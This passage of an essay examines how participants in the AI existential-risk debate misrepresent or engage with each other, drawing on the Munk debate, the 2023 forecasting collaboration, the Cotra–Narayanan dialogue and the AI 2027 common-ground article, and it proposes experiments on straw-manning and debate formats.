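Two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries that the models made of speakers' views, then reviewed what the models had extracted from them. In the first round, in 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. After the method changed, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. The second round used the same 30 summaries, so its results may be slightly too favorable. More importantly, the students checked only the extraction of arguments. The 82% and the types of disagreement come from later steps, for which the researchers report how often the models' answers matched, and matching answers can be wrong.

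The 9,182 pairs also overlap, because they come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, each of which appears in dozens of pairs. The researchers allowed for this when calculating uncertainty and still found an excess of causal and forecast disagreements on existential risk. But all the speakers were guests on one podcast, and most of those paired never spoke to each other. If they had, some might have discovered that they meant different things.

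The method also can't detect a straw man. One of LeCun's extracted premises is that "doomers" assume superintelligence will arrive as a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over. Many risk advocates don't assume this, including those who worry about gradual disempowerment. The models classified the premise as factual because it describes what people believe, but *Why They Disagree* does not assess whether premises are true. None of the seven disagreements with Yampolskiy involves this premise, because his extracted argument doesn't address what risk advocates assume. A speaker can therefore misdescribe the other side without adding to the count of factual disagreements, so the low count shows only that speakers rarely contradict each other about facts.

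Koçak, Puranam and Truong note that the adversarial collaboration also found that people disagreed about causes and forecasts, not morals. The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it looks, because the collaboration asked people for probabilities, and a moral disagreement has little effect on how likely someone thinks extinction is. Moral disagreement shows up when people decide what to do about a given probability, and Bristow and colleagues found it there in the dispute over present harms.

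### The comparison nobody has made

The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had already spent months in a tournament full of arguments about AI risk and ended with risk estimates below 1%, so anyone those arguments could easily persuade was probably no longer among them. The concerned participants had been recommended by others as good advocates of their view. Exchanging arguments may have much more effect on people who have never heard the other side properly, and they make up most of the public. The groups were also very small, and in a group of 11 the median is the sixth person's answer. Participants had only eight weeks, which is a short time in which to give up an outlook on how the world changes.

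Experience in other fields suggests that complete conversions are rare even under good conditions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One of these was that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. It's hard to say whether the AI participants were more stubborn than these scholars. Fifteen of the 22 changed their estimates, but a skeptic's move from 0.10% to 0.12%, for example, would hardly count as a change of belief.

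The project counts somewhat against the simplest incentive explanation, that only money and fame keep people apart. The skeptical superforecasters had no AI company to defend and no following to please, and the published report gives every participant an alias. If the explanation were right, they should have moved furthest, but their median moved by only 0.02 points. Incentives may matter more for the concerned participants, many of whom work on AI safety. A commenter on the institute's summary argued that these participants had more to lose from changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. They still moved more than the skeptics.

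The main difficulty in testing whether straw men have slowed convergence is that everyone in the collaboration took part in a fair exchange of views. No similar group spent the same eight weeks reading caricatures of their opponents. Without that comparison, the results can't show whether fair exchange kept the gap from widening, which would be a benefit even though the estimates barely moved. The results are therefore consistent with the possibility that straw men could be doing real harm.

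The missing group wouldn't be expensive to add. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people with different views, including many who are undecided, and randomly assign them to read an opponent's own words, a caricature of the same length, or nothing about the opponent. Everyone would estimate the risk beforehand, immediately afterwards and some months later. If the people who read caricatures ended up further apart than the others, and stayed there, that would show that misrepresentation does measurable harm. The undecided would matter most, because a bad description of a position can put them off it, and they may never read the original.

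## What different debate formats achieved

The 2023 collaboration took eight weeks, a team of moderators and participants who could spare dozens of hours. Most arguments about AI risk happen in cheaper ways, such as an evening on a stage or an exchange of articles. Anyone with a transcript can compare these formats by looking for four results:

- Each side accepted the other's summary of its view.
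- Somebody named a crux.
- Somebody recorded a prediction that events could prove wrong.
- Somebody revised a claim.

Fair summaries and agreed forecasts don't show who was right, since both debaters can still be mistaken. But readers can check whether a debate produced them without first settling the dispute, and a debater whose summary has to satisfy the opponent can't present a straw man as the opponent's view.

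### The Munk debate

At a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Audiences in this Canadian series vote before and after each debate, and the team that gains support wins. LeCun and Mitchell won with a swing of three points, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

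The debate's final vote count is uncertain. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and that 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. The first result was 61% in favour, and the final one was 64%. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, did not know how many people had replied.

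Even a perfect count would be weak evidence of who argued better. If one person in ten on each side switched, support would fall from 67% to 63.6% (0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 33), almost exactly the official result. Both teams would have been equally persuasive, but the larger side had more people to lose. The totals also don't show how many people changed sides, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. If the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have switched. The votes show little more than that most people who voted after hearing two prominent skeptics still supported the motion.

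A vote against the motion was also ambiguous, because LeCun and Mitchell opposed it for different reasons. Griffiths (2023), who moderated the debate, interviewed the speakers beforehand. LeCun told him that people will build superhuman AI and that making it safe is "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines safe. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would become autonomous enough to replace people in the near future, and thought society had enough layers of protection to withstand a shock. Evidence of rapid progress would count against Mitchell's view but not LeCun's.

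### How the speakers missed each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, listed five ways he thought the two sides had talked past each other. He favours the motion, but he also criticised his own side.

- LeCun saw no existential risk because people will solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. One could argue in the same way over whether fire threatens a city that has a good fire department.
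- The speakers drifted from whether AI is a threat to how soon it might become one, and to whether language models would be the dangerous kind. The motion specifies neither a date nor a type of AI.
- They chose arguments partly for the impression these gave of each side.
- They drifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do. Byrnes pointed out that someone can think alcoholism a serious problem and still oppose prohibition.
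- Mitchell turned to priorities, arguing that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

The interviews support his second point. Mitchell told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, so her opposition depended on a time limit that the motion didn't contain. Byrnes also thought Bengio had come close to conceding that the danger matters only if it is less than 20 years away. But Bengio had made his actual view clearer in a short interview with Griffiths than he did on stage, saying that people should start work whether superhuman AI was three years away or 30.

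Tim Scarfe and David Foster, in a commentary for the podcast MLST, objected instead to the case for the motion. They found the panellists' arguments largely speculative and said that Tegmark had offered no credible mechanism for extinction. Tegmark had sketched three for Griffiths: an AI that relentlessly pursues a badly chosen goal, a malicious person who uses AI to kill, and competition that forces companies, armies and governments to hand their decisions to machines. These are outlines, so it was fair to ask for the missing steps, which a more polite debate or a more precise motion would not have supplied.

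One skeptic, commenting on Von Wendt's article, thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and regretted that the organisers had invited Tegmark, but still moved towards Bengio's view, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the skeptic already believed. A listener can think one team argued better and still move towards the other's view, which is another reason not to treat the vote as a measure of which team argued better.

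### Four results in Toronto

Neither Von Wendt nor Byrnes mentions a speaker summarising an opponent's view in a way the opponent accepted. LeCun's remarks to Griffiths suggest that he would have struggled to do this. He rejected the idea that an intelligent system will necessarily dominate, and brought up orangutans, as he and Zador had in 2019. In his own interview, Bengio argued from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on that idea. LeCun also described Bengio as worried more about immediate threats than about an AI takeover. That was half right, because Bengio put malicious users first but also named loss of control.

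Griffiths asked which argument on the other side deserved the most credence, which was a good question for finding cruxes. Mitchell chose malicious use, though she doubted that AI would give people a uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity. Tegmark didn't choose one and instead explained why he had become more hopeful. LeCun told an interviewer that today's chatbots would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, which he did not expect. So he and his opponents disagreed partly about whether scaling up language models would lead to human-level intelligence. If it would, LeCun's case depends on people abandoning those models in time. His opponents weren't at the interview to take up this point.

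Byrnes proposed another crux five days after the debate. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build an obedient human-level AI, while Byrnes believes LeCun's design would produce machines with no regard for people. If Byrnes is right, LeCun's argument that good people's AI will stop bad people's AI also fails, because nobody would have a good AI.

LeCun bet that within five years autoregressive language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, would disappear, replaced by something more controllable. He deserves credit for setting a deadline, June 2028, but the outcome will be weak evidence for or against the motion because the replacements could be safer or more dangerous.

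The clearest correction happened in writing. Von Wendt's table of the speakers' positions gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio commented that this range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, and von Wendt changed the table. Without this correction, a skeptic who relied on the table would have attacked a straw man in good faith.

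Von Wendt instead suggested that Bengio might have done better that evening with a partner like Yudkowsky, because an extreme ally makes a moderate one look reasonable. This may well be good advice for winning a vote, but it would also have given LeCun and Mitchell an easier target, and refuting that partner would not have answered Bengio's arguments. Pinker's complaint that staged debates are a spectator sport seems fair here.

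### A dialogue in print

Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at Open Philanthropy who worries about a sudden jump in AI's abilities, discussed the pace of progress with Narayanan in April 2025. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* begins with Cotra trying to restate his view accurately. In Cotra's summary, the outside world limits the speed of AI development because an agent that books travel, for example, has to learn from failures in real conditions, where data come slowly and few people want to be test subjects. Narayanan called this "mostly correct" and added that programmers won't always have to write code for unusual cases, because AI can learn to handle them, though often only inside real organisations.

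Later Narayanan tried to state her worry, asking whether she thought companies would develop powerful systems in secret. She corrected him too. She worried that companies would sell just enough to keep going while using AI mostly to speed up AI research, so that AI's effects on everyone else would arrive late and all at once. Narayanan expected these effects to be gradual whatever happened inside the companies, and agreed that they had found "a key point of disagreement".

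Narayanan accepted that several observations would change his mind or move him a long way. Cotra proposed most of them, and the one about cybersecurity was his own:

- AI learns in games and simulations and then copes with messy real tasks.
- A small team builds an agent that shops or plans weddings reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- Attackers gain on defenders in cybersecurity as AI improves.
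- AI companies let their own systems lead teams and move large sums of money.
- By 2026, there is a general personal assistant good enough that people want to use it.

The fourth came out of an exchange that could easily have gone wrong. Narayanan said that demanding costly precautions against a danger without warning signs was like demanding preparations for aliens who might land tomorrow. He added at once that he was comparing only the structure of the arguments. Cotra accepted this and proposed something to measure, which he said would be "really strong evidence". The fifth has a date, and companies now sell assistants meant to do this kind of work. Neither Narayanan nor Cotra said how reliable the assistant had to be, so whether these are good enough is a matter of judgement.

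Cotra also got a conditional concession from him. She asked what he would do if a trial found that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox. He preferred stricter checks on the materials. When she asked what should happen to AI development until those checks were in place, he said that "some version of a pause" could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the AI from attackers, which it wouldn't if freely downloadable models were just as capable. They did not agree on whether to restrict such models in advance.

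Cotra asked most of the questions, so the dialogue contains far more about what would change Narayanan's mind than about what would change hers. A second conversation in which Narayanan asked most of the questions would have filled that gap.

### Common ground on paper

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote an article with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. The two teams already knew each other's work. They had debated aloud, as the AI Futures Project mentions in its reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, though a blogger complains in *On different worldviews* that a debate between the camps left too little time for their central disagreements. They had also criticised each other at length in writing, and each side had caricatured the other once or twice. Narayanan and Kapoor had told their readers why a middle ground was hard to find.

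Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in November 2025. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the teams together and wrote the first draft, which the others rewrote until they were satisfied it represented their views. This format builds in accurate restatement, because each team can strike out any sentence that misdescribes its views. The table gives the main points. "Strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

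| Subject | What both teams accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The next few years | Until strong AGI arrives, AI is a normal technology and spreads gradually | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI | If companies develop and deploy it within a decade, the results won't be normal | Whether that is more likely than not |
| Benchmarks | By 2027 or 2028, AI may outscore the best humans on most existing tests | How closely test scores track useful work |
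| Everyday tasks | At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Whether developers will fix such failures within about ten years or need much longer |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and nobody should rely on it alone | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI |
| AI that improves AI | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether it leads to an explosion or stalls for lack of real-world data |

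Both teams also want independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and neither would let current AI control critical systems. They reached these positions without agreeing on when strong AGI will arrive.

Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. They all say that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* side accepts this "only barely". Someone who sees a 45% chance of strong AGI before 2029 could sign that sentence, and so could someone who sees a 1% chance. Shared forecasts can also be wrong. They all expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI's progress in mathematics since they made that forecast makes it look doubtful, if mathematics counts as science.

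The article contains less about what would settle the dispute. Three of its authors had spent two days at a July 2025 workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The forecasters in the 2023 collaboration had similar trouble finding near-term questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. If both teams expect the same things until 2029, events before then can't do much to favor one view over the other unless those shared expectations turn out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept one clear test: strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or was no longer useful. Both teams promised to work on measurements that would distinguish their two predicted futures earlier.

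The *AI 2027* team also reported that its median dates for strong AGI had moved later, from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. The team attributed the change to events and to improvements in its forecasting model, so it can't be credited to the joint work.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on what people need, whatever they forecast. They argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Few people on either side would object, but the two sides would probably disagree again once someone proposed a particular treaty and its cost.

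### Rapoport's rules and the ideological Turing test

Rapoport's rules would require debaters to do on purpose what Cotra did in her first question. Anatol Rapoport was a mathematical psychologist, and Dennett's version of his rules has four steps:

1. Restate the opponent's position so well that they wish they had put it that way.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely shared.
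3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

A risk advocate could apply these rules to what LeCun told Griffiths. A fair restatement is that engineers will build advanced AI in stages, starting with systems less intelligent than people, and will drop any design they can't make safe, as they dropped nuclear-powered cars. The advocate can agree that scaled-up chatbots would be unsafe, and may have learned that LeCun expects safety to take long and arduous work. The criticism can then start with the premise that matters rather than with whether LeCun is naive. That premise is that developers will notice the danger before it is too late and will stop even if a competitor doesn't.

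An ideological Turing test is stricter because the imitation has to be as clear and persuasive as a proponent's own statement, according to EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*. The judges don't know who wrote what, so the test also removes a weakness of Rapoport's first rule, under which an opponent may approve a mediocre summary out of politeness.

The result depends on what the judges have to do. A post on Econlib describes a forerunner from 1972, in which students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Each group rejected more of the statements its opponents had written for it than of those its own members had written. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, by contrast, both parties imitated each other convincingly to 746 readers, who each saw 16 statements and earned a bonus for guessing which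 were genuine. A risk advocate may recognise a sentence as typical of risk advocates and still disagree with it, so judges checking for a straw man should say both whether they accept the statement and whether it sounds authentic.

Attempts to use the test on AI risk have been partial. In the 2023 collaboration, participants listed their opponents' best arguments, but nobody mixed those lists with ones the opponents had written themselves and asked the opponents to tell them apart. A full test would also need longer answers than the one-line reasons that Brand and colleagues used. For example, a skeptic might write 300 words on why a robot could resist being switched off, and when it wouldn't. Anyone who thinks the argument is about a lust for power would reveal that misunderstanding in an answer of this length.

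Petrova (2026), in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*, suggests that the test could help to evaluate programmes for resolving conflict. It could also evaluate debate formats if speakers made the other side's case in writing before and after the event. Asking them whether they felt friendlier would be a poor substitute, because Gamba and colleagues found that arguing the other side's case could make people feel friendlier whether or not they argued it convincingly.

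### Time, iron men and willing partners

The most common objection to these practices is that restating people's views takes time. The Munk debate had about 40 minutes of open discussion. If each of the four speakers had spent one minute restating each opponent's view, and each opponent had taken a minute to correct them, this would have taken 16 of those minutes. Griffiths was already interviewing everyone before the debate, so he could have asked each speaker to summarise an opponent's view and sent the summary to that opponent for correction. Younis found that a bare restatement earned no more trust than silence, which suggests that a speaker loses little by going straight to their own case when there is no time for restatement and correction.

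A critic may also not know whose view to restate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three skeptics from the AI company Mechanize, say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that they want to engage with their critics but have "no standard argument to respond to". They have a point, because a loose community can't approve a summary of its view the way a named person can. A critic who answers Russell or Cotra accurately has at least answered a view that someone holds, provided the critic doesn't then claim to have refuted the whole side.

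Steelmanning, or constructing the strongest version of an opponent's argument, can misrepresent the opponent by substituting a stronger argument, where a straw man substitutes a weaker one. Suppose a risk advocate decides that Mitchell's best argument is Narayanan's, that organisations take decades to adopt new technology, and produces evidence of rapid adoption. That evidence doesn't address what Mitchell told Griffiths, which is that language models lack the knowledge people gain from living in the world. The advocate has refuted an iron man and may sincerely believe they were being kind. They can avoid this by first getting Mitchell to approve a restatement of the original argument, and then presenting any improvement as their own.

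A harder objection to answer is that people who agree to write together may be unusually moderate or agreeable. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts aren't moderate, since its members think superintelligence is more likely than not within a decade. But they and Narayanan had chosen to cooperate, and Cotra told him she was "somewhat sympathetic" to one of his main points. Yudkowsky and Andreessen might not agree on enough to write a joint article.

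But the same people behaved differently in different formats, which temperament alone can't explain. The two teams caricatured each other in separate articles and described each other fairly in a joint one. LeCun and Bengio ended the 2019 Facebook thread with a fairly precise account of where they disagreed, and neither Von Wendt nor Byrnes reports anything comparable from the 2023 staged debate. However, the joint article came after months of argument, so practice may have helped as much as the format, and LeCun and Bengio had different partners on the two occasions. To separate these causes, researchers could recruit pairs of opponents willing to do either a staged debate or a joint article, assign each pair a format at random, and have people who don't know the study's purpose score the transcripts and articles for the four results.
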